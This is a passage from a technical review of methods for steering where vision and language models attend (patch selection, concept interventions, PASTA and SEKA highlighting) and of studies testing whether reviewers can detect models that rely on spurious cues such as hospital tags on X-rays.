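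A control also has to be as strong as the guidance it replaces. *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest* (2026) gives an example from a method that reweights selected image patches inside a vision-language model without human guidance. One random control changed the same number of patches, and another changed them by the same amount. Both improved the results modestly, but less than the real method did. A weaker control might have shown no improvement, which would have made the whole gain seem to come from choosing the right patches.

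Equal strength doesn't always mean an equal λ, because the same weight can have a much stronger effect with one kind of map than with another. The fair procedure is to try the same range of weights for every kind of guidance, choose the best for each on separate validation data, and then run the final test once. At least some of the validation data should come from a source that doesn't share the training data's proxy.

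Every condition needs several training runs, with the spread between runs reported alongside the average. Shrestha and colleagues could show that differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points were noise only because they averaged five runs. This is harder with robots, because each new policy needs hundreds of physical trials. A team limited to 90 trials would probably learn more from running 30 on each of three trained policies than from running all 90 on one.

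The test must also be one that a model can't pass while ignoring the guidance. For questions about photographs, that means using altered objects, like the cat that became a dog. Researchers should also report accuracy on the unaltered examples, so that readers can see any loss caused by the guidance. Where the marks can be made worse in steps, as Reich and Schultz did with their looser matching, the gain should shrink as the marks get worse. Shuffling and blurring existing maps takes no further work from the annotators, so a team that already has gaze recordings needs only computing time to run these checks.

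## Does it help to redirect a model while it is in use?

Redirecting a model on a single case has produced large gains on benchmarks but no clear gain in the main trial with real users. In that trial, people who could change where an image classifier looked made no better decisions than people who could only read its explanations. Language models respond much more strongly to redirection, and highlighting text has raised their scores by 50 points or more on some tests. In those tests, however, the experimenters did the highlighting and usually knew which sentence mattered.

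### Choosing where a bird classifier looks

The classifier CHM-Corr identifies bird species by comparing pieces of photographs. It first finds the 50 training photographs that look most like the new one. It then cuts the new photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of patches, compares them with the corresponding patches in each of the 50, and predicts a species from the similarities. To explain its answer, it shows five training photographs of that species and marks the pairs of patches that match best.

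*Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) presents CHM-Corr++, an interface that lets people edit this comparison. The user clicks the patches that should count, and the model compares only those and produces a new prediction and explanation. The user can repeat this as often as they like. In one example, the model called a cardinal a summer tanager when it used only patches from the bird's body. When the user added the beak, the prediction changed to cardinal.

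The team tested the interface with 18 people, mostly master's and doctoral students in machine learning, who made 1,400 decisions. In each decision, a participant accepted or rejected the model's prediction for one photograph. The model had got half of the 600 photographs right, so guessing would score 50%. For 560 of the decisions, people saw only the fixed explanation. For the other 840, they could also redirect the model, and did so 1.93 times on average. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

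| Model's original prediction | Fixed explanation | Editable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 85.21 | 86.79 |
| Wrong | 60.13 | 59.39 |
| All | 72.68 | 73.57 |

The overall difference of 0.89 points is far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.749). The reported averages and spreads give a 95% interval of about −4.6 to +6.4 points for the difference, so redirection could still produce a worthwhile gain. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because this calculation treats 70 batches of 20 decisions as independent although only 18 people produced them.

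The hard part of the task was rejecting wrong predictions, and redirecting the model didn't help users do that. Its effect on users depended on whether the model changed its answer.

| What happened after redirection | Correct decisions (%) |
|---|---|
| Right answer stayed the same | 90.80 |
| Right answer became wrong | 75.21 |
| Wrong answer stayed the same | 52.55 |
| Wrong answer changed to another wrong one | 62.11 |
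| Wrong answer became right | 65.43 |

When the model's answer was wrong and stayed the same, users accepted it almost half the time. They seem to have been reassured that the answer hadn't changed, though the photographs in these cases may also have been harder for people to judge.

They had some reason to be reassured when an answer didn't change. Nguyen and colleagues don't give the number of cases in each row, but the averages imply that roughly three quarters of the right answers stayed the same, compared with between 28% and 47% of the wrong ones. This was still a weak clue, because someone who accepted every answer that stayed the same and rejected every answer that changed would have scored between about 64% and 73%, no better than people did with the fixed explanation.

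The trial also didn't test whether the new prediction was more accurate than the old one, which is what a radiographer would most want to know. Participants always judged the original prediction. If someone's clicks changed the model's answer from "summer tanager" to the correct "cardinal", the participant still had to reject "summer tanager", and the new answer served only as a hint.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lack of improvement. First, most of the birds are centred and easy to see, so the model usually attends to a sensible area already. They expect redirection to be more useful in cluttered scenes, which they did not test. Second, the classifier has faults that choosing different patches cannot fix. If the correct species is not among the 50 candidates, changing how they are compared cannot produce it. In one case, the model misclassified a chipping sparrow as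 a Baird's sparrow, and a user's redirections then led to three other wrong sparrow species in turn.

A third possibility is that the participants knew too little about birds to guide the model. The team recruited them for their knowledge of machine learning, and someone who can't tell a vesper sparrow from a savannah sparrow won't know which image patch distinguishes them. A trial with birdwatchers would better test whether human knowledge helps.

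### Marks as part of the input

CHM-Corr can use a selection of patches because it works by comparing patches. An ordinary image network can't take a user's marks as input, so researchers have to design and train one that can. *Visual Attention Prompted Prediction and Learning* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) does this with a system called VAPL. The user marks some areas of an image as indispensable and others as precluded, and leaves the rest undecided. A clinician might mark a suspicious spot on a scan as indispensable and a scanner artefact as precluded.

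VAPL turns the marks into a mask of pixel weights and multiplies the image by it. Precluded pixels get a weight of zero. To compute the other weights, VAPL makes 5,000 copies of the image. Every copy shows the indispensable pixels, while each undecided pixel appears in about one copy in ten. The network scores each copy, and a pixel's weight is the sum of the scores of the copies that show it. In the full version, a small extra network adjusts the scores before they are summed. An indispensable pixel ends up with roughly ten times the weight of an undecided one because it appears in roughly ten times as many copies. The network then classifies the weighted image.

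The paper defines the score as the network's confidence in the correct class. Nobody knows the correct class when the model is in use, so a working version would need a substitute, such as the network's current prediction.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for an unguided network, for RES-G, a method that uses marks only during training, and for VAPL.

| Task | Unguided | Marks in training only (RES-G) | VAPL |
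|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic tumours | 85.09 | 89.89 | 92.31 |
| Lung nodules | 66.40 | 68.56 | 69.45 |
| Man or woman in a photograph | 68.35 | 71.33 | 73.36 |
| Natural or urban scene | 93.42 | 95.91 | 96.39 |

VAPL did best on all four tasks, but RES-G achieved 59% to 84% of VAPL's gain without needing anyone to mark new images. VAPL's lead over RES-G was 0.5 to 2.4 points, and that can't all come from marks made at the time of use, because VAPL also trains its network differently.

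The marks in these tests came from existing image annotations. No clinician redirected the model, and the annotators were not responding to its mistakes. On medical images, such marks may also give away part of the answer, because a radiologist has to find a nodule before outlining it, and the outline comes close to revealing that a nodule is present.

The marks were incomplete, as a busy user's would be, and filling in the undecided areas raised accuracy from 89.25% to 92.31% on the pancreas scans and from 67.18% to 69.45% on the lung scans. But if the user wrongly marks the tumour as precluded, the mask removes it from the image, much as a wrong gaze estimate hid the fork from the robots described earlier.

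### Correcting a concept instead of a region

A person can also correct what the model believes it has found, without saying where it should look. This requires a concept bottleneck model, which works in two stages. Detectors first estimate whether each of a list of named concepts is present in the image, and a front end then predicts the label from those estimates alone. In symbols,

*ĉ*ₖ = *g*ₖ(*x*) and *ŷ* = *h*(*ĉ*₁, …, *ĉ*ₘ),

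where *x* is the image, *g*ₖ the detector for concept *k*, and *h* the front end.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives the example of a detector that reports dots on unmarked skin. The user changes the dots concept from 1 to 0, and the front end predicts again. Suppose the front end scores a skin lesion as 2 × dots + 1 × asymmetry − 1.5 and converts the score to a probability of disease with the logistic function. With dots at 1 and asymmetry at 0, the score is 0.5 and the probability is 0.62. After the correction, the score is −1.5 and the probability is 0.18. The user can see exactly why the answer changed, which is rarely possible after moving a network's attention from one region to another.

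In most published tests, software makes the corrections from the dataset's own labels. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports simulating interventions this way. It corrects related concepts in groups, and its models become more accurate with each group. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) raises the values of concepts that the labels list as present, which increases accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, from 81.74% to 87.06%. The correction fixes 41.08% of the wrong predictions and spoils 2.67% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 photographs, it fixes about 75 predictions and spoils about 22, even though it relies on the correct labels.

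A simulated intervention can nearly give away the answer. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) classifies images from written captions and reports gains of 12.2 to 13.8 points from what it calls human intervention. Software simulates this intervention by adding the top-ranked concept of the image's true class to each caption. On flower photographs, this raised accuracy from 60.6% to 72.8% on the 20 classes the model most often got wrong. A botanist who could supply that concept would usually know the flower already. The gains show that the model responds to corrections, and they set an upper limit on what an informed user could achieve by making them.

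Correcting concepts one at a time is also slow. A standard model detects each concept separately, so correcting one leaves related ones unchanged. A user who changes a bird's wing colour may also have to change its back colour, even though the two usually go together. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) adds a module that learns these relationships and updates the other concepts after each correction. A standard model also discards each correction once the case is finished. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) stores corrections in a memory and applies them to later images on which the model is likely to make a similar mistake. This saves work if the cases are alike, but it would also spread mistaken corrections to later images.

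Real users behave less consistently than simulated ones. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports two user studies, one of them with lay people, in which participants could correct a model's concepts. They made fewer corrections as the studies went on. The paper suggests that they had learned how the model behaved and no longer needed to experiment, but it can't rule out that the novelty had worn off. In the lay study, people continued to make more corrections when the model had got the concepts wrong, which favours the first explanation. Participants also reported relying more on their own intuition than on the model's predictions, to which they gave little weight. If that is typical, correcting a model's prediction may change few decisions, because the person correcting it has already decided.

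### How PASTA changes attention weights

With a language model, the user can highlight part of the prompt, such as an instruction at the end of a long document. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA (Post-hoc Attention Steering Approach), which uses these highlights to change the attention weights directly, without changing the model's parameters.

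A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes several sets of attention weights side by side, and each set belongs to what researchers call a head. In the heads it steers, PASTA multiplies the weight of every token outside the highlight by a small number α, then divides all the weights by their new total so that they add up to one again. If the highlighted tokens together held a share *H* of the attention, their new share is

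*H*′ = *H* / (*H* + α(1 − *H*)).

Suppose the highlighted tokens held 0.10 of the attention and α is 0.01, the value the team used. Multiplying the other tokens' 0.90 by α shrinks it to 0.009. The new total is 0.109, so the highlighted tokens' share rises to 0.10/0.109, or about 0.92. Multiplying the highlighted weights by 100 would give the same result, but the team found scaling down numerically more stable.

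The rule preserves the ratios of attention among highlighted words. If one highlighted word held 0.08 and another 0.02, they end up with 0.73 and 0.18, still about four to one. Adding a large constant to both would have made them almost equal, erasing most of the difference in how the model weighted them. But the highlighted text's final share of attention still depends on its starting share. Highlighted tokens that held 0.01 in total end up with 0.50, and ones that held 0.50 end up with 0.99. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) instead adjusts the proportion of attention on the highlighted text as the model runs, which avoids a fixed factor and a long search for suitable attention heads.

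PASTA has to search for the right heads to steer because steering every head made LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, perform worse on a formatting task than not steering it at all. Heads have different functions, and a head that tracks grammar can't do so if nearly all of its attention goes to one sentence. The team steered one head at a time on 1,000 training examples from each of four tasks and ranked the heads by the results. PASTA then steers only the heads that rank high on all the tasks. Steering between 50 and 100 heads worked best for this model.

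The table shows LLaMA-7B's results as percentages. In the first task, the model had to give a person's occupation in JSON, a structured data format. In the second, it had to replace "he" and "she" with "they". In the third, it had to name a person's occupation from a biography, and in the fourth, it had to prefer a new fact in the prompt to an old one. The plain prompt had no highlights. In the row with worked examples, the prompt included three solved cases before the question.

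| Method | Valid JSON | Pronouns | Occupation | New fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 60.0 | 71.8 | 87.4 | 58.5 |
| Asterisks around the text | 18.6 | 39.1 | 90.6 | 57.7 |
| Three worked examples | 84.9 | 59.1 | 88.8 | 87.5 |
| PASTA, heads chosen on the other tasks | 88.2 | 83.7 | 93.5 | 98.8 |
| PASTA, heads chosen on all four tasks | 96.6 | 96.4 | 95.3 | 99.6 |

The abstract reports an average improvement of 22% for this model. This is the difference in points between the last row and the worked examples, averaged over all the team's measures. The fourth row is closer to what a user would get, because people highlight text for tasks on which nobody has tested the heads. It scores about 12 points higher than the worked examples on the same average.

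Strong steering can also make a model follow an instruction at the expense of the content. GPT-J, an older model, produced valid JSON 28.8% of the time without steering and 91.5% with it. But the share of answers that also gave the right occupation fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. PASTA had shifted attention toward the highlighted instruction and away from the biography, which contained the occupation. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off and recommend steering a moderate number of heads.

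Increasing attention to the whole user prompt can do similar damage. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) tried this on models trained for conversation. The models made better use of the prompt but did worse on DROP, a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic.

### How SEKA changes the keys

PASTA can only rewrite a head's attention weights after the model has computed them. The full table of weights grows with the square of the text's length, so modern systems avoid storing it. FlashAttention, a widely used method, computes attention in pieces and never holds the whole table. PASTA can't be combined with FlashAttention, so it gives up the savings in time and memory.

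Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, solve the problem by intervening one step earlier. Every token has a key, a list of numbers that other tokens use to decide how much to draw from it. A token that is looking for information has a query of the same length. The attention score is the product *q*·*k*, divided by a constant, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. Their method, SEKA (Spectral Editing Key Amplification), changes the keys of the highlighted tokens:

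*k*′ = *k* + *gPk*.

Here *P* is a projection that keeps only the part of the key lying along certain directions, and *g* sets how strongly to amplify that part. For example, if the key is (2, 1), *P* keeps only the first number, and *g* = 1, then the new key is (2, 1) + (2, 0) = (4, 1). For a query (1, 0.5), the score rises from 2.5 to 4.5, leaving out the constant. This multiplies the token's weight by *e*², or about 7.4, before the softmax normalises the weights. If the token held 0.10 of the attention and nothing else changed, it would now hold 0.45.

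But the same edit can lower attention. For a query (−1, 0.5), the score falls from −1.5 to −3.5 and the token's share of attention from 0.10 to about 0.015. SEKA therefore works only if the queries tend to align with the directions it amplifies, whereas PASTA raises the highlighted tokens' share in every steered head by construction.

To find suitable directions, the team had another language model write pairs of unrelated sentences with a question about each. One sentence, for example, is about a portfolio manager who allocates capital across equities and bonds. SEKA records the keys for "capital" with no question, with a question about the manager, and with an irrelevant question about a climate model. For each head, it then uses a standard matrix decomposition to extract the directions most closely associated with relevance. It can also use another projection learned from the irrelevant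 questions. SEKA edits only the heads whose keys differ enough between the relevant and irrelevant questions. About 50 samples were usually enough for stable results.

A variant called AdaSEKA learns four sets of directions from different kinds of data and mixes them according to the query vector of the prompt's last token. It leaves users fewer settings to tune. Two of the four sets come from the training data of benchmarks that the team also used for testing, so AdaSEKA has an advantage on those benchmarks.

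Li and colleagues tested five models on three of PASTA's four tasks, dropping the JSON task because current models almost always get it right. The table gives results in per cent for three of the models. In the random column, SEKA edited the same kind of heads but used random directions instead of learned ones.

| Model and task | Plain | Asterisks | PASTA | Random | SEKA | AdaSEKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
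| Qwen3-4B, new fact | 45.0 | 57.7 | 97.2 | 95.0 | 99.0 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, occupation | 79.8 | 82.9 | 89.6 | 86.6 | 91.0 | 91.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, pronouns | 93.1 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 90.4 | 95.2 | 94.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, new fact | 37.6 | 45.5 | 76.8 | 86.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, occupation | 85.2 | 90.9 | 88.5 | 88.0 | 90.3 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, pronouns | 98.4 | 98.9 | 91.0 | 96.3 | 98.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemma3-4B, new fact | 55.0 | 57.6 | 78.4 | 95.1 | 98.0 | 98.7 |
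| Gemma3-4B, occupation | 89.9 | 91.0 | 82.6 | 85.6 | 92.4 | 92.9 |
| Gemma3-4B, pronouns | 41.3 | 38.9 | 67.4 | 53.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 |

All three models gained most from SEKA on the new-fact task. With Qwen3-4B, random directions gave 50 of the 54 points gained. Random directions still lengthen the keys of the highlighted tokens, so most of that gain came from where the highlight was placed. Learned directions mattered more in other cases. They accounted for 28 of the 40 points that Gemma3-4B gained on the pronoun task. On the new-fact task, Gemma3-12B rose from 45.3% to 63.1% with random directions and to 98.9% with learned ones. Learned directions also prevented losses, since random directions made several of the other results worse than a plain prompt.

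The methods differ more clearly in speed than in accuracy. Without steering, a model with 8 billion parameters took 0.55 seconds per prompt on prompts of about 4,400 tokens. SEKA added 0.03 seconds, AdaSEKA 0.27 and PASTA 1.03. When the model handled ten prompts at once, PASTA also needed 23 gigabytes of extra memory, while SEKA needed hardly any.

Steering strength, or gain, is a harder problem for everyday use. The team tuned it separately for each model and task on held-out examples. For Qwen3-4B, the best gain was 1.56 on the new-fact task and 0.16 on the pronoun task. For Gemma3-12B, some of the best gains were negative, so the edit subtracted the directions it was supposed to amplify. Someone who highlights a clause in a contract has no solved examples for tuning the gain, so a general tool would have to use one setting for everything.

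### Marking the text in the prompt

A much simpler method is to mark the important text with asterisks, quotation marks or tags, without changing the model. The tables above suggest that this has become more effective. With LLaMA-7B, asterisks reduced the share of valid JSON from 60.0% to 18.6%. With the newer Qwen3 models, they improved results on every task, and with Qwen3-14B they slightly outperformed SEKA on occupations and pronouns. They are still weak when the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training, as on the new-fact task.

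Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *It Is Not About What You Say*, compared marking with PASTA on questions about a passage of text. They tested four models on three datasets, with the question either before or after the passage. PASTA gave the best result in 6 of the 24 cases, and some form of marking did in the other 18. Average accuracy was 49.4% for PASTA, 48.7% for the best marker (a pair of tags containing the word "emphasize") and 43.2% without emphasis. Marking had more chances to give the best result, since they tried four markers and could also mark the question and passage together, which PASTA can't do because nothing would remain to scale down.

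Scores depend heavily on the choice of marker. On questions taken from Google searches, with the question before the passage, GPT-J scored 33.3% without emphasis, 69.0% with the "emphasize" tags around the passage and 26.9% with asterisks. Asterisks around the passage also reduced Llama-2's score from 46.3% to 31.6%. But the "emphasize" tags can lower scores too. In a further test with the passage first, putting them around the question cut Falcon-7B Instruct's score from 39.8% to 12.6%.

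Some of this may have little to do with attention. Shaier and colleagues measured the average attention on the marked text in two GPT-2 models and found no consistent link with accuracy. One kind of marker could raise accuracy by several points while attention stayed the same, with the larger passages and questions unchanged. A marker may simply make the prompt look more like texts in which an answer follows. The scoring is also rough, because it only checks whether the output contains the reference answer. In one setting it counted 58.1% of Llama-2's answers as correct, while a manual check of 100 answers found 82% correct.

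Moving the passage in front of the question, without any emphasis, raised average accuracy from 36.4% to 49.9%. This gain is larger than the average gain from emphasis, and reordering requires no decision about what to highlight, so it is worth trying first. Marking and reordering also work with models that people reach over the internet, while PASTA and SEKA need access to the model's internal computations.

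Emphasis helped more on questions that a model could not answer from memory. When steered towards the question, GPT-J improved from 27.9% to 59.9% on these, and from 56.4% to 76.8% on questions it could answer from memory. The already higher score on the second group also left less room for improvement, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### When the highlight is wrong

In the PASTA and SEKA benchmarks, fixed rules chose the highlights, so no user had to read a long document and decide which sentence mattered. The rules picked the final instruction for the formatting and pronoun tasks, and the first sentence, which states the occupation, for the biographies. For the new-fact task, they picked the sentence with the new fact, for example that a former basketball player now plays baseball. The highlight therefore points straight at the answer, and a score of 99% mainly shows that the model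 can follow it.

Small errors in a highlight seem to reduce accuracy only slightly. *PRISM-Δ* (2026), which describes another steering method, replaced some of the highlighted tokens in the biography task with irrelevant ones. With a Qwen3-4B model, accuracy fell from 92.38% to 91.42% when 10% of the tokens were wrong and to 89.75% when 20% were. The larger drop, 2.6 points, is small next to the 11 points that SEKA gained on the same task with a model of the same size. But four fifths of the highlight was still right, so the test covers only small mistakes in highlighting.

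Highlighting the wrong sentence should do far more harm. Suppose the right sentence holds 0.30 of a head's attention and the user highlights a different one that holds 0.10. PASTA's rule reduces the right sentence's share to 0.003 before renormalisation and to 0.003/0.109, or less than 0.03, afterwards. The steered heads then give it very little attention, even though they originally gave it more than the highlighted sentence. Other heads may still carry the information, so the answer need not change, but the stronger the steering, the less likely the model is to recover from the user's mistake.

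Highlighting a broad stretch of text can help if it leaves enough out. Language models tend to miss answers in the middle of a long text, and Li and colleagues tested this with 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer. Highlighting roughly passages 5 to 25 with SEKA substantially improved answers from the middle, while highlighting all 30 slightly worsened the weakness in some cases. With PASTA, either choice generally left the model below its unsteered score. The experimenters didn't need to know which passage held the answer, but they did know that the middle was the weak spot. Strong steering there could favour the middle at the expense of the ends, so they had to adjust how many heads SEKA edited to get a more even result.

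## Can reviewers tell when a model relies on the wrong cue?

Reviewers usually can't tell that a model relies on the wrong cue unless they already suspect that cue. A radiologist can cross out the hospital's tag only after someone has noticed that the classifier depends on it. In one study with 200 reviewers and another with 457 clinicians, explanations of the model did little to expose that kind of fault.

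### Models with a known fault

Adebayo and colleagues wanted to know whether an engineer who receives a finished network could find its fault from explanations alone. They needed models with known faults. Besides the tag, they added a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. They did this with hand X-rays, knee X-rays graded for arthritis and photographs of ten dog breeds.

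They checked each model with the pasting test described earlier, and they call its result the spurious score. For a cue *c* that goes with class *j*, it is

score(*c*, *j*) = P( *f*(*x* with *c* added) = *j* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *j* ),

where *f*(*x*) is the class that the model predicts for an image *x* without the cue. If 360 of 400 films switch to pre-puberty, the score is 0.9. Besides the cut-off of 0.85 for faulty models, the team set one for sound models, which had to score below 0.1 for every cue and class. The experiments therefore cover only clear cases. A model that switches on half the films may be harder to catch.

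### What the maps revealed

The team compared attribution maps from faulty and sound models in three ways, using the similarity scale described earlier. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

| Measure | Maps compared | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Faulty model on images with the cue, against an ideal map that marks only the cue | The map exposes the cue |
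| Cause for concern | Faulty and sound models, both on images without the cue | Nothing looks unusual to a reviewer who has no images with the cue |
| False alarm | Sound and faulty models, both on images with the cue | The sound model looks faulty |

They tested plain gradients and three related methods, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Integrated gradients add up the gradients as the image fades in from black. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. These are the results for the hand X-rays.

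| Measure and cue | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue, tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known cue, blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern, tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Cause for concern, blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm, tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

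Someone who suspects the tag and looks at tagged films can find it with any of the four methods, and the stripes gave similar results. But the blur models' maps bore little resemblance to the ideal one, even though these models had passed the same 0.85 cut-off and so did depend on the blur. Blur is a texture spread over a region rather than an object with an outline, which also makes it hard to penalise during training.

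Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no sign of the fault to a reviewer who has only untagged films. Their figures are less clear. A similarity of 0.37 is weak on their own scale, so the faulty model's maps did differ from the sound model's. But a real reviewer has only one model, with no sound version to compare it with. Two sound models trained from different random starts might also differ this much, and none of the measures covers that comparison, so the low similarity values are hard to interpret either way.

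### Why sound models looked faulty

The false alarms are the more damaging result. On the hand X-rays, the gradient maps of sound models resembled the tag-only map almost as closely as those of faulty models did. On the dog photographs, they resembled it slightly more closely (0.76 compared with 0.71 for the faulty models). An engineer who used these maps to confirm her suspicion that a model relied on the tag could have rejected the sound model and kept the faulty one.

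Part of the explanation is that the maps and the spurious score measure different things. The score counts only changed answers. If the tag raises the probability of pre-puberty from 0.02 to 0.05, the answer doesn't change and the score stays at zero, but the gradient at the tag isn't zero. Software also often scales each map to its brightest point, which can make a weak effect look strong.

The tag's printed letters also form many sharp edges against the dark film, and the first layers of convolutional networks respond to edges. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the maps from methods like guided backpropagation barely change when the parameters of the upper layers do. Such a map can look much the same whatever the network has learned to do with the edges. This fits the test results, in which guided backpropagation was the best method for finding a known tag and also the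 most prone to false alarms on the hand films. Other research they cite suggests that even plain gradients in ordinarily trained networks may not mark the features that decide the class.

The similarity scale may also account for some of it. Most of an ideal map is black, so any map with large dark areas matches it there.

### Named concepts and influential training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that don't produce a map. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) measures how much a class depends on a concept that the reviewer names. For "hospital tag", the reviewer collects images with and without tags and records the network's internal activations for both. A linear classifier trained to separate the two sets of activations gives a direction that represents the tag. TCAV then measures whether the pre-puberty score rises when the activations move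 in that direction. The team repeated this 100 times for each concept to rule out chance directions.

TCAV identified the faulty models when given the tag or the stripes as concepts, but failed when given the blur. It was also less prone to false alarms than the maps. When given only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, it showed no significant difference between faulty and sound models. A reviewer who never thinks to test for the tag would therefore learn nothing about it from TCAV.

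Software that proposes concepts by cutting images into segments helped very little. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested, and it didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

The other method ranks the training images by their influence on one prediction. If the reviewer starts from a tagged film, the most influential training films include more tagged ones when the model is faulty, which is a useful clue. But the reviewer has to pick a tagged film and then notice what the top films have in common. A standard check on such rankings can also mislead. It counts how many of the most influential films belong to the same class as the test film, and this figure improved when the model was faulty, presumably because a model that sorts by tag treats all the tagged pre-puberty films as similar.

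### Two hundred reviewers

In the user study, 200 participants acted as the engineer. They assessed a dog-breed classifier and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend it for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model, while 52 had no familiarity with the field. They saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, in the control condition, only the model's predictions. The team warned one of two groups that the model might rely on spurious cues. These are the median ratings.

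| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, none of the three explanation methods led people to reject the faulty model. Its median rating fell from 4 to 3 with each method, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant, so the explanations did raise some doubt. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and an undecided engineer may well approve the model. With influential images, the sound model also got a median rating of 3, so those images made people more cautious without helping them tell the two models apart.

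With a warning, only people who used TCAV rejected the faulty model, giving it a median rating of 2. Adebayo and colleagues treat this as the one success. However, the sound model's median with TCAV also dropped, from 4 to 3, so the gap between the two models was one point with or without the warning. The warning seems to have made people stricter in general, which pushed the faulty model below the middle of the scale, but medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

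SmoothGrad also separated the models by one point in both groups, and its medians were the same with and without the warning. This is surprising because the maps did highlight visible cues in the measurements. People may have seen the highlighted cue but not known how much weight to give it.

### A classifier in the reviewer's place

A reviewer can miss a model's fault because the explanation contains no trace of it or because the reviewer can't see the trace. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tried to separate these possibilities by replacing the reviewer with a trained classifier.

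For each cue, they trained 100 image models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They generated explanations from 70 models of each kind and trained the classifier to tell which kind an explanation came from. Its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 30 models of each kind is the Explainer Divergence Score. A score of 50% means the classifier did no better with the explanations than it would have by guessing. Because the score is always an accuracy, it can be used to compare explanations that are maps with those that are concepts or training images, which the measures of Adebayo and colleagues can't do.

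The images were simple drawn shapes from two collections, dSprites and 3dshapes. The cue was a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe or random noise over the whole image. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent. The "hardest" columns cover images without a cue, from a class that the cue didn't go with.

| Explanation and cue | dSprites, all | dSprites, hardest | 3dshapes, all | 3dshapes, hardest |
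|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps, square | 79.9 | 59.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Maps, stripe | 83.1 | 68.9 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Maps, noise | 71.7 | 61.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Influential images, square | 88.7 | 86.0 | 67.5 | 61.5 |
| Influential images, stripe | 88.1 | 82.9 | 86.7 | 84.4 |
| Influential images, noise | 79.5 | 70.7 | 70.3 | 64.5 |
| Concepts, square | 71.5 | 57.8 | 59.5 | 56.2 |
| Concepts, stripe | 70.7 | 59.6 | 72.0 | 63.6 |
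| Concepts, noise | 74.4 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 56.6 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier could identify a faulty model almost every time from a map of an image unrelated to the cue. Cardozo and colleagues see no obvious sign in those maps that a person could use, but they did not test this with people. They conclude that explanations often contain a good deal of information about a fault, and that researchers should look for ways to extract it.

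This fairly corrects the claim that the explanations themselves are uninformative, but it gives a reviewer little help. The classifier learned from labelled explanations of 140 models, half of which relied on the cue it would later have to detect. An engineer has no such collection for a cue she doesn't know about. A more relevant test would train the classifier on models that relied on squares and stripes, then have it recognise one that relied on noise. The classifier may also be detecting another effect of training on altered images rather than the reliance itself. Drawn shapes are also far simpler than X-rays, so the near-perfect scores may not hold for X-rays.

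Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in the similarity measures. They compared ideal maps, constructed for an artificial task, with maps of pure noise. On the known-cue measure, the noise maps scored 0.965 and the ideal maps 1.000, while the score of the team's classifier dropped from 82.3% to 51.2%. Adebayo and colleagues report that two random images score almost zero on the same scale, so the two teams presumably prepared their maps differently. A similarity value means little without a random baseline computed in the same way.

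### Clinicians and a biased model

Doctors have an advantage over the dog-breed reviewers, because they know which parts of an X-ray matter. Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues tested whether this knowledge is enough to tell when a model relies on the wrong cue, in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with their symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

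Two cases came without a model's predictions, and six came with them. In three of those six, the model was systematically biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map over the X-ray. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* includes one of these maps, from a model that the team had trained to predict age but presented as a pneumonia detector. The map highlights bone, well outside the lungs. The patient didn't have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it.

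Without a model, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
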